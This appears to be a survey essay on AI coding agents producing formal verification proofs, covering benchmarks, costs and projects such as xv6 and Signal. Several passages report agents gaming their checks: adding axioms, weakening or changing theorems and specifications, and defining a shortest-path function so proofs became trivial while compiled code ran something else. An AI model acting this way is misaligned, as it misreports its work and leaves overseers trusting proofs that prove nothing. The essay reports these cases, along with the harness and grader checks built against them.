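Aria runs Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.7 inside a *harness*, a program that checks the agent's work. The harness gives the agent the name of a lemma. The agent reads the project's files and writes a complete proof, which the harness runs in Rocq. If the proof fails, the harness returns the failing line, the error message and the goal at that point, and the agent can retry up to 30 times in the same conversation. The four Iris modules took about 380 hours of model time, or 321 seconds per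 lemma on average, and nobody intervened after the start. The hardest lemma took 4.7 hours. Kan and colleagues used a flat-rate subscription, so no dollar cost per lemma is available.

An agent that can edit files can make a file compile without proving the lemma, for instance by deleting the lemma or weakening its statement. The harness therefore blocked edits that added placeholders, axioms or new imports, and checked after each attempt that the target lemmas were still there and unchanged. The agent had no access to the internet or the project's version history, where it could have found the original proofs.

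The agent could probably still read other proofs in the project. Kan and colleagues write that they removed only the proof under test, which would leave the human proofs of neighbouring lemmas in place. Elsewhere they describe the files as lacking "the target proofs", and since nearly every lemma was a target, some of the neighbouring proofs may have been Aria's own. Either way, the agent often began by finding a similar lemma and adapting its proof. This help is available to an engineer extending a mature library but not to one starting a new library.

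The model had probably also seen much of Iris in training, because the library is public and about ten years old. Kan and colleagues argue that it did not reproduce the proofs from memory, since all but the trivial proofs it wrote differ from the originals. This is weak evidence, as it was for the systems tested on seL4. The iris-lean lemmas are a better test, since nobody had proved them in Lean before. But the corresponding Rocq proofs were public, so the model may have seen the arguments in training and only had to translate them.

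The first-attempt rate bears directly on the case against single-shot generation because the harness did not let the agent compile anything itself. For nearly four in five Iris lemmas, Rocq accepted the model's first full proof, written without any earlier feedback on that lemma. The model was from 2026 and had far more information than GPT-4 had in *Selene*, since it could read anything beforehand and its conversation could include work on up to five preceding lemmas.

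The other fifth needed both feedback and a strong model. The open model Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 both proved all of a set of 40 Iris lemmas with short proofs, although Kimi K2.6 took about seven times as long. Across the wider library, Kimi K2.6 often failed on lemmas whose proofs are longer than about 50 lines, even after 30 retries. Claude Opus 4.7 proved those too, some with proofs longer than 200 lines.

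### A repository newer than the model

RAIN, an agent Zhou and colleagues published in October 2026, provides better evidence about memorisation. It works on complete Rocq scripts and can search and read the whole project. When a proof fails, RAIN adds the goal and assumptions just before the failing line to Rocq's error message. It also temporarily skips the failing branch so that the model gets errors from later branches at the same time.

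Zhou and colleagues tested RAIN and three general-purpose coding agents on 100 random theorems from CoqStoq, the test collection built for Rango. They then chose 100 proofs from Parcas, a Rocq project about the running time of parallel programs. Its author first uploaded it on 29 May 2026, five weeks after the release of the DeepSeek model used in the test. Each agent tried each theorem ten times, and the table gives the share of all runs that succeeded.

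| Theorems and model | RAIN | Claude Code | OpenCode | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoqStoq, DeepSeek-v4-flash | 89.8% | 85.7% | 86.3% | |
| CoqStoq, Qwen3.5-Flash | 36.7% | 24.2% | 26.4% | |
| CoqStoq, GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | | | 94.7% |
| Parcas, DeepSeek-v4-flash | 93.3% | 88.4% | 90.1% | |

All three agents did slightly better on the new project than on the old ones. If they had depended heavily on remembered proofs, their success rates should have fallen. They cannot have recalled the proofs from a public copy of the repository, although the model may still have known similar proofs from related projects, and the agents could read the rest of Parcas, including its other proofs.

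On the CoqStoq theorems with human proofs of up to 30 steps, 95.7 percent of RAIN's runs succeeded, compared with 51.8 percent on the 11 theorems with longer proofs. RAIN proved 9 of those 11 at least once in ten runs, so repeated sampling worked well. An agent's success still falls with proof length, but the drop comes at much longer proofs than it did for GPT-4 in *Selene*.

### Holding the model fixed

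Most agents use newer models than the systems they outperform, but a few experiments ran both methods on the same model.

PALM is a good comparison because it combines the methods that Ahn and colleagues say will stall. It retrieves lemmas, has the model write a complete proof, repairs common errors by fixed rules and falls back on CoqHammer. With DeepSeek-v4-flash and up to 40 attempts per theorem, PALM proved 61 of 93 CoqStoq theorems. RAIN proved 84 of them in a single run. One run can involve dozens of model calls, so comparing attempts exaggerates RAIN's advantage, and Zhou and colleagues don't compare the two systems' costs. RAIN also proved 68 of 71 theorems from another Rocq library. Cobblestone, which splits a failed proof into subgoals by a fixed procedure, proved 38 of those with three times as much time per theorem.

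The agent's lead is substantial, but PALM's 66 percent is also far above where the early seL4 experiments levelled off. PALM with DeepSeek beat RAIN with Qwen3.5-Flash, which proved 55 percent of the full CoqStoq sample in ten runs per theorem. A strong model in a restricted system can therefore do better than a weaker one in an agent.

Tu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to test several systems on 641 *verification conditions*, statements that a tool generates from a C program and that together imply its correctness. PALM proved about 65 of these, COPRA 179 and AutoRocq 198. COPRA is a step-by-step search that shows the model Rocq's errors and backtracks by a fixed rule. It closed most of the gap between PALM and AutoRocq without much of an agent's freedom, so most of that gap had little to do with such freedom. PALM also ran on an older version of Rocq, which may have reduced the number of proofs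 it found.

Tu and colleagues replaced Rango's trained model with GPT-4.1 and compared it with AutoRocq on a sample of 70 conditions. Rango proved 8 and AutoRocq proved 31. They conclude that AutoRocq's advantage comes from its agent design, but the comparison probably overstates this advantage because Rango's prompts were meant for a model trained to use them.

Agents lead in Lean as well. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) compared provers on two benchmarks of small verified programs in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. Agents based on Claude Code did best, substantially ahead of specialised models that write whole proofs, though the underlying models also differed. They also found errors in the reference specifications of 80 of the 161 problems in one benchmark, CLEVER, so some low scores on such tests may come from faulty problems.

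### Taking tools and freedom away

Tu and colleagues also tested AutoRocq with parts removed or changed. The full agent proved 31 of their 70 conditions. It proved 21 when it could not search for lemmas and definitions, and 27 without error messages. When it searched after one error instead of waiting for three, it proved 26, perhaps because irrelevant results distracted the model.

Afonso and colleagues published ProofCoder in November 2026 and compared it with AutoRocq on the same models. AutoRocq chooses among its tools, but its prompts encourage particular actions at particular points. ProofCoder can inspect earlier proof states, query Rocq and rewrite any part of the script at any time. Before each action, it also writes a short explanation, including its diagnosis of what went wrong last time. The test contained 200 conditions from a verification competition and 80 from Linux kernel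 code. The table shows how many each version proved with GPT-6 Sol.

| Version | Competition programs (200) | Linux (80) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCoder, writing whole proofs | 120 | 48 |
| ProofCoder, one tactic at a time | 119 | 46 |
| One tactic at a time, no explanations | 115 | 40 |
| One tactic at a time, no explanations, AutoRocq's way of going back | 115 | 35 |
| Whole proofs, restarting after every error | 81 | 24 |
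| AutoRocq | 94 | 38 |

Nobody knows how many of these conditions are provable, so even the best version may be closer to the maximum than the numbers suggest.

Writing whole proofs worked as well as writing single tactics, so the length of what the model writes at once isn't the problem with single-shot generation, provided that the model can check and correct the result. Restarting after every error lost a third of the proofs on the competition programs and half on Linux, even though the model still had Rocq's feedback. An agent that keeps the correct part of a proof doesn't have to get every step right in the same attempt, and it is this requirement that makes qⁿ fall so quickly for long proofs.

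Afonso and colleagues also credit the written explanations for ProofCoder's lead, but these account for little of it on the competition programs. Without them, and with AutoRocq's method of backtracking, the agent still proved 115 conditions, compared with AutoRocq's 94. Most of the difference must come from something else, possibly the prompts or the software that manages the conversation. On Linux, the same restricted version did slightly worse than AutoRocq, so the explanations and ProofCoder's own backtracking could account for its whole lead there. The explanations had a clearer effect on cost, which more than doubled without them when the agent worked one tactic at a time.

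Changing the model mattered about as much as changing the agent. When Afonso and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-6 Sol, ProofCoder's whole-proof version proved 7 more of the competition conditions and 17 more of the Linux ones. With GPT-6 Sol running both agents, that version proved 26 more competition conditions and 10 more Linux conditions than AutoRocq.

Removing the extra proof states and later errors from RAIN's feedback lowered its success rate per run only slightly, from 90.9 to 86.8 percent. That version still received Rocq's ordinary error messages, so the test doesn't show how RAIN would do without feedback. Together with Aria's first-attempt rate, these results suggest that for most lemmas, a strong model needs little more than access to the project. Feedback matters more for the rest, especially if the agent can keep what already works.

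### Working alongside a person

The lemmas in these tests had fixed statements, but in a real project the definitions change. *Agentic Proof Automation* (Xu and Odersky, 2026) describes how agents handled such changes in a project at EPFL. Xu and Odersky wrote the definitions and most theorem statements for a type system that tracks which resources a program can use. Agents running several Claude and GPT models from late 2025 wrote most of the proofs. The project grew to more than 14,000 lines of Lean.

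In one typical task, the prompt asked only for a proof of `step_preserves_eval`, a theorem that relates two ways of describing how a program runs. The agent read the related definitions, chose induction and wrote a proof skeleton with the harder cases left open. It then made 23 edits and ran Lean 18 times. The first 17 runs returned errors, and on the last Lean accepted a 240-line proof.

The agents completed 164 of the 189 tasks, or 87 percent, some with human help. Of the 189 tasks, 32 were questions or routine chores. The other 157 involved proofs, and the agents completed 132 of them, or 84 percent. They did best at repairing proofs that a changed definition had broken, where they could still see the intended approach in the broken proof. They completed 43 of these 48 tasks and needed help in only 8 percent.

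After Xu and Odersky added memory that programs can modify, one proof could not be repaired, and an agent reported that its theorem, about hiding unused resources, no longer held. The new rules let a program read any memory cell, including hidden ones. Xu and Odersky confirmed the mistake and had the agent correct the rules. In the seL4 tests, by contrast, the model had no way to report that a statement might be wrong.

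The agents' failures resemble those of simpler methods. They sometimes missed a lemma because its name didn't suggest its use or because it was in an unexpected file, and then tried to prove it again. They also got lost in proofs that needed several new auxiliary lemmas, unless a person divided the work into stages. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after this study, so some of these weaknesses may have shrunk.

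### What a proof costs

Published costs vary by a factor of almost a hundred, mostly because of the model.

| Agent and model | Theorems | Average cost per theorem |
|---|---|---|
| RAIN, DeepSeek-v4-flash | CoqStoq | $0.014 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-v4-flash | CoqStoq | $0.028 |
| RAIN, GPT-5.4 | CoqStoq | $0.52 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | CoqStoq | $0.62 |
| ProofCoder (whole proofs), GPT-6 Sol | Competition programs | $0.08 |
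| AutoRocq, GPT-6 Sol | Competition programs | $0.18 |
| CoCo-Prover, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | VERINA | $0.42 |
| CoCo-Prover, GPT-5.6-Terra | VERINA | $1.30 |

The figures from different studies are not directly comparable because the CoqStoq figures cover only theorems that both agents in a pair proved at least once, the competition program figures include failures, and the figures for VERINA (the benchmark of small programs that Xin and colleagues used for comparison) include only successes. Dividing the total cost by the number of proofs gives about $0.14 per proved condition for ProofCoder and $0.38 for AutoRocq.

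With RAIN, GPT-5.4 cost about 36 times as much as DeepSeek but raised the success rate per run by only three percentage points. It would usually be cheaper to try DeepSeek first and use GPT-5.4 only on the theorems DeepSeek fails to prove. In one test, RAIN used a mean of 3.05 million tokens per theorem but a median of only 403,000, so the average understates how many tokens the hardest theorems need.

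CoCo-Prover, the system in the last two rows, applies the same idea within a single task. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how it keeps a graph of open goals and the lemmas they depend on. It tries automatic tactics first, which require no model call. For each remaining goal, a model decides whether to attempt a proof, propose a helper lemma that several goals can share, or abandon the current approach. The model also decides how much reasoning to use. On small programs, with GPT-5.6-Terra, CoCo-Prover cost 10 to 20 percent less than Codex on the problems both solved. In a test on 30 problems, removing the helper lemmas raised the cost by 42 percent and lost three of the 30 proofs.

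### Interdependent tasks and seL4

CoCo-Prover's advantage was much larger on Vero, a benchmark of 43 tasks derived from whole Lean repositories. Each task contains many proof obligations that share definitions and helper lemmas, and an agent must prove them all to solve the task. With a limit of $30 per task, general-purpose coding agents solved 1 task with GPT-5.6-Terra, 3 with Gemini-3.5-Flash and none with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. CoCo-Prover solved 23, 26 and 6 with the same models. Yao and colleagues suggest that a long conversation about many goals overwhelms an ordinary agent. They also report that coding agents often cheated on hard problems by adding axioms or changing the theorem.

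Vero is the clearest case of coding agents stalling on interdependent proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) also reports weak preliminary results for an agent on a benchmark based on a verified cryptography library. Aria avoided the difficulty because people had already divided Iris into lemmas, and its harness assigned them one at a time and started a new conversation after at most six lemmas. Evidently, an agent that can search a repository can't necessarily organise a large proof.

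seL4 lies between these cases, since its lemmas already exist but depend on one another across many files. Kan, Zhou, Afonso, Tu, Xu, Yao and their colleagues all worked in Rocq or Lean, and none of them tried an agent on seL4. In their experiments, the strongest method and the best-known benchmark never met.

The published averages give a rough estimate of what such a test would take. If FVEL's 29,125 seL4 theorems were as easy for an agent as the Iris lemmas were for Aria, they would need about 2,600 hours of model time and 44,000 checks. At RAIN's prices, the model would cost about $400 with DeepSeek or $15,000 with GPT-5.4. Checking could be the larger problem. It would take about 730 hours at one minute per check, but almost 15,000 hours at 20 minutes, which is realistic for seL4's ordinary setup. Separate small sessions, like those in *Selene*, would greatly reduce this time. They would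 help less whenever an agent added a helper lemma to a file that many others import, because Isabelle would have to recheck all of those files.

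## Building and maintaining a whole verified system

In most experiments so far, people had already decided what to prove. A team verifying a new system has to decide which properties every operation must preserve, what each layer can hide from the layers above, and which lemmas several proofs can share. A bad decision may not cause a problem until later, and the problem may appear in a file that is itself correct.

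### An invariant that is too weak

In the printer queue project, suppose each job consists of a number and a document, and `cancel 7` removes the first job numbered 7. The queue's invariant is `no_repeats`, so the same job cannot appear twice. A second file, for the printer's control panel, contains the theorem that no job numbered 7 remains after `cancel 7`. The proof gets stuck because the invariant allows a queue with a letter followed by a photo, both numbered 7. These are different jobs, and cancelling removes only the letter.

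Better premise search and more attempts cannot help, because the theorem is false for that queue. To make this theorem about the control panel true, someone has to go back to the queue's own file and replace `no_repeats` with the stronger invariant that all numbers differ. Every queue operation then has to preserve that invariant. `cancel` does, by `cancel_sublist`, because removing jobs cannot create a duplicate number. Adding a job preserves it only if the new job gets an unused number. The easiest way to guarantee this is to add a counter field to the queue, which needs its own invariant that every number in the queue is lower than the counter.

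An agent that works only on the control panel might instead add to its theorem the assumption that all numbers differ. The proof assistant would accept the proof, but any later proof that used the theorem would have to establish the assumption, and the invariant still wouldn't imply it.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe the same problem in a real file system. Their xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and Claude Code agents helped them write 1.6 million lines of Rocq about the compiled code in 102 days. The agents' first invariants for the file system, such as limits on the number of links to a file, were strong enough to show that the kernel never panics (stops because of an internal error), but they did not connect disk blocks to files and directories. Without that connection, the proof of every system call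 had to reason about individual bytes. Each proof also had to show that the file system would survive a crash followed by recovery from the log, where xv6 first records a group of writes so that it can complete them after a power failure.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich intervened by setting a boundary at the log, so that proofs above it deal with a single step from the old disk contents to the new. They also required invariants that relate disk blocks to files and directories.

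In general, they found agents effective at proving things about a function once it had a clear specification and clear invariants, but "not at all good at" introducing suitable abstractions. When the goal was vague, an agent could add lemmas and special cases for days without getting closer to a proof. In one such case, the agent changed xv6's code and added an axiom to get around a bug it had not recognised. They responded by discarding the work and stating the goal more precisely. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each.

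Other agents could sometimes find what was wrong with a design. One agent spent about two days revising its plan for the buffer cache, where the kernel keeps copies of disk blocks. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then had two more agents review the plan, and the agents sketched the main definitions in Rocq without the proofs. After about ten rounds over a few hours, the original agent finished the proofs in two hours. Some of the weakness therefore comes from how a single agent works through a long task, and people can change that without a better model.

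Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a similar division of labour. Claude Code completed many complex proof steps alone, but needed a human "project manager" to guide it through the whole formalisation.

### Vero: 43 projects, all or nothing

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents organise a project. They translated 43 software projects into Lean, 13 from verified code in Dafny, Verus or Rocq and 30 from Python libraries. The projects contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, and none had public Lean proofs. They fixed the definitions and specifications in advance, but the agents had to find any helper lemmas.

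In *proof-only* mode, the agent received finished code and had to prove its specifications. In *code-and-proof* mode, it also had to write the code. It had 90 minutes per project, and a project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification. The table also shows the share of individual specifications proved. For the three weaker configurations, this share was calculated by adding up the published results for each project.

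| Model and agent | Code and proof: projects solved | Specifications | Proof only: projects solved | Specifications | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, Codex | 27 | 87% | 25 | 86% | $68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 8 | 60% | 10 | 73% | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 at medium effort, Codex | 2 | 65% | 6 | 60% | $24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 2 | 47% | 2 | 46% | $17 |

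Ye and colleagues conclude that the gap lies in "repository-scale organization" rather than local proof skill, because the best agent proved most specifications but often failed to finish the project. A calculation supports part of this conclusion. If GPT-5.5 had proved each specification independently with probability 0.873, it would have been expected to finish fewer than one of the 43 projects. It finished 27, so its failures must be concentrated in the other 16.

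One of those projects, piggybank, is a blockchain contract that holds money. All four configurations, in both modes, proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the same six. The 17 concern a single call, such as the rule that inserting a negative amount fails, while the six concern every state the system can reach or a whole sequence of steps. For example, one of the six requires the contract's recorded balance to match the balance on the blockchain. Proving this takes induction over the steps, with an invariant that no single call supplies. As with the duplicate job numbers, the agents needed a stronger general statement before they could prove the one they had.

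The successful runs suggest that much of the work is finding such statements. In the 82 runs that solved a project, helper lemmas made up over 70 percent of the typical proof, and 80 runs used at least one helper for several specifications. Specifications that needed a chain of four or more helpers in one of GPT-5.5's solutions were also much harder for the other configurations and modes. In proof-only mode, their success rate was 39 percent, compared with 80 percent for specifications that needed no helper.

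Referring to another module made little difference to how often specifications failed. They failed more often when they used one of the project's helper definitions (by 14.9 percentage points) or called the same function repeatedly (by 11.7 points). This narrows the first premise of Ahn and colleagues' argument, because spreading facts over many files seems to matter less than having to reason through what those facts mean.

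The conclusion about organisation goes somewhat further than the evidence. A high success rate on easy specifications does not show that an agent has the proof skill for the hard ones. Some failures had other causes. In base58, the grader rejected 28 of GPT-5.5's proofs because they used a tactic that relies on compiled code instead of Lean's kernel. Claude Opus 4.8 was still writing proofs when time ran out, so more time might have raised its score.

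Effort also made a large difference. In code-and-proof mode, the same model in the same agent solved 27 projects at the higher effort setting and 2 at the lower one, for about three times the cost. In Yao and colleagues' later test, with a lower spending limit, ordinary agents solved far fewer projects than CoCo-Prover, which plans shared helper lemmas explicitly. Better organisation therefore helps when the budget is tight, but a strong model with more to spend can apparently achieve much of it unaided.

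Proofs can be easier when the prover is also free to write the code. In five runs, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, usually slower one that met the same specifications. It then proved all 250 specifications in those runs, compared with 201 for the original code. A team verifying an existing kernel rarely has that freedom, because its users also need the kernel to be fast.

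### The compiled code of 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a far larger body of proof. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length in its title.

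The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that finds crashes by running programs on large numbers of generated inputs, a method called fuzzing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that, for 239 of the test programs, any input under 64 MB leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A fuzzer can check this only for the inputs it tries.

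The fuzz tests also determined what to prove. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted the existing tests into formal specifications, which Claude then proved in Rocq, so people didn't have to define what each library should compute. A typical binary has about 18,000 instructions, and its proof is about 600,000 lines long. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML. It also proved the stronger result that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library follows the published standard for its data format.

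The guarantees apply to a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V processors, and only to the code that the tests can reach. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which run different compiled code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows that the restriction to RISC-V is not fundamental. A team using AI models with expert guidance proved how a complete x86 program, including the standard C library built into it, behaves under Linux. Leip notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

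### AlphaProof Code and Signal

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 2026) introduced AlphaProof Code, a Google DeepMind system whose agents write proofs in Lean. The agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. Such protection is a stronger property than the absence of crashes, since a program can run without crashing and still reveal a secret.

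According to Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts decided what to prove, and agents based on the Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs in four weeks. People had to review only about one percent of the code base. Sources differ on the proof's length. Kohli and Chaudhuri give more than three million lines, Schock more than six million, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) about 6.5 million. If the one percent refers to the Lean code and the larger counts are right, people still had to read more than 60,000 lines, about seven times the length of the seL4 kernel in 2009.

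The proof covers a small test program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages, not all of libsignal, the library that the app uses.

### How interdependent are these proofs?

Neither total is a good measure of how hard the proofs were to organise. The table compares seL4's first correctness proof with xv6 and a typical binary from the OSS-Fuzz libraries.

| | Code | Proof | Main result |
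|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 in 2009 | 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 of them covered by the proof | 200,000 lines | The C code does only what the abstract specification allows |
| xv6 | 8,725 instructions | 1.6 million lines | The kernel maintains its invariants, and certain shell commands print the right output |
| Typical library binary | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 lines | The test program does not crash |

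Proofs about machine code are longer because they deal with registers, addresses and individual instructions. The agents' proofs are also longer because Kaashoek and Zeldovich had them avoid powerful search tactics and write out each step, which makes the proofs faster to check. In seL4, the `wp` tactic automates many of these steps, which keeps the scripts short.

A better measure of interdependence is how many other proofs a single changed invariant would affect. The 180 million lines concern 123 separate libraries, so strengthening an invariant for libexpat doesn't affect the proof for an image decoder unless they share code. Even within one library, a proof that nothing crashes can ignore much of what the code computes. In seL4, by contrast, `valid_objs` occurs in lemmas about many kernel functions, and the refinement and security proofs build on those lemmas. The OSS-Fuzz result shows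 that agents can verify a great deal of software, but it is much weaker evidence that they could manage proofs as interdependent as seL4's.

Signal's proof connects machine instructions to cryptographic guarantees, so it probably has many layers too. But a program for messaging between two people has fewer operations that can interfere with each other than a kernel does.

xv6 is the closest match. Its functions share page tables, locks and a file system, several processor cores can run the kernel at once, and everything has to fit together in a single theorem. If Kaashoek and Zeldovich did all the human work full time, it took little more than half a person-year, compared with 20.5 person-years for seL4's correctness proof. The results are not equivalent. The xv6 proof goes down to the hardware and covers a file system, but it does not show that programs keep their data secret from one another,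 as seL4's confidentiality proof does. Nor does it show that every program eventually gets to run. xv6 is also a well-known teaching system, and the researchers could build on years of earlier work, including Iris. Still, the comparison suggests that agents can handle highly interdependent proofs if people design the invariants and layers.

### Keeping the proofs up to date

Verified software changes like any other software, and every change can break proofs. Some breaks are superficial. For example, if a developer adds a variable to a definition, Isabelle may stop generating the name `ntfnptra`, and a proof script that refers to it fails even though its reasoning is still correct. Others are real, because the change has made a lemma false or an invariant too weak.

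Agents are already good at repairing proofs after superficial changes. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed xv6's source, the compiler could choose different instructions and move code to new addresses, which affected proofs throughout the project. Each time, an agent repaired all the affected proofs within several hours. It also wrote scripts to make the next repair easier, for example by replacing fixed addresses with names. Xu and Odersky's agents likewise did best at repairing proofs after a definition changed.

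Changes to specifications were much slower. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich tried to prove that the `echo` command prints the right text, their specifications of the system calls turned out to be too weak. They discovered the gaps one at a time, and strengthening a specification and repairing the proofs took about an hour each time. The agents also had more trouble revising existing proofs than writing new ones, and tended to return to the old design unless someone supervised them closely.

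A project can limit how far a change spreads. For each kernel function, the xv6 project has separate files for the specification, the facts about the compiled code, the proof, and the links to the functions it calls. Each proof assumes only the specifications of the called functions, so Rocq can check all the proofs in parallel. Separate files also made it clear which ones an agent was allowed to edit. When everything about a function was in one file, agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier.

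Anthropic used a similar arrangement when a team of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The agents worked from a shared graph of intermediate theorems, with statements and proofs in separate files to speed up compilation. Each statement had a plain English description so other agents could find and reuse it.

Two further projects indicate how much human attention such changes need. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 Rocq theorems about functions in a decompression library. Agents needed 1,595 sessions on `lzma_decode` to build proofs and carry changes through them, and people approved every change to the models and specifications. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents wrote most of a proof that a fast processor design behaves like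 a simpler one. For a large reorganisation, the researchers reworked one instruction as an example, had an agent do the rest, and checked about 500 lines of definitions by hand. The agents also found that the fast design allowed behaviour the simple one forbids, and suggested the correct fix.

All these projects used Rocq or Lean, so they do not show how quickly agents could repair seL4's Isabelle proofs. Slow proof checking would probably be the main obstacle in seL4. An agent that needed 20 rebuilds of 20 minutes each would spend almost seven hours waiting. The xv6 agents benefited from a tool that keeps Rocq's state and rechecks a file only from the first change onward. A similar tool might help with seL4, but it would not help with changes to definitions that thousands of other lemmas use.

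The seL4 maintainers' reports show that a new feature can require substantial proof work. Until 2026, the confidentiality proof required a fixed schedule, built into the kernel, for switching between groups of isolated programs. Proofcraft changed the kernel so that a running system can switch to another schedule, and had to extend the proofs to match. The real-time configuration required wide-ranging changes to the kernel and its interface, and verifying it took years. Even moving existing results to another processor takes a long time. For 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft announced functional correctness in April 2024, integrity a year later and confidentiality in August 2026.

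### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof assistant cannot check that a statement expresses what people wanted. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications, building models and choosing abstractions. They work for a verification company, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the experience with xv6 supports it.

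A specification can be true and still too weak. An image decoder that always returned a blank picture would satisfy the property that Claude proved for the OSS-Fuzz libraries. One way to test a specification is to check whether it rules out known bugs. Schock reports that DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and the agents proved that both versions were unsafe. The specification therefore rules out those two bugs, though it may miss others.

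The code in the theorem may also differ from the code that runs. While developing Vero, Ye and colleagues found that an agent had defined a shortest-path function as whatever answer the specification accepts, which made the proofs trivial. It had then used a Lean feature to make the compiled program run an ordinary algorithm instead. The algorithm's output matched the reference on 20,440 generated graphs, but the agent had proved nothing about the algorithm. Vero's grader now rejects this feature.

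In xv6, the theorem about surviving crashes was empty because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so no changes had to survive a crash. Rocq had accepted the proof. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read it in full. They learned of the problem only when they asked an agent to archive the documents for finished work and it replied that this part was not finished.

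They have since corrected the theorem, and their main result is now easier to judge because it concerns only what a user can observe. If someone types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of the listed errors. Readers still have to trust the hardware model, but not the specifications of individual functions, because Rocq would reject the final proof if those did not fit together. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested the model against an emulator, a physical RISC-V board and a simulated processor. When they could not complete a proof, they also found a mistake in the official RISC-V model, which let one processor core restore a page-table entry that another had just cleared.
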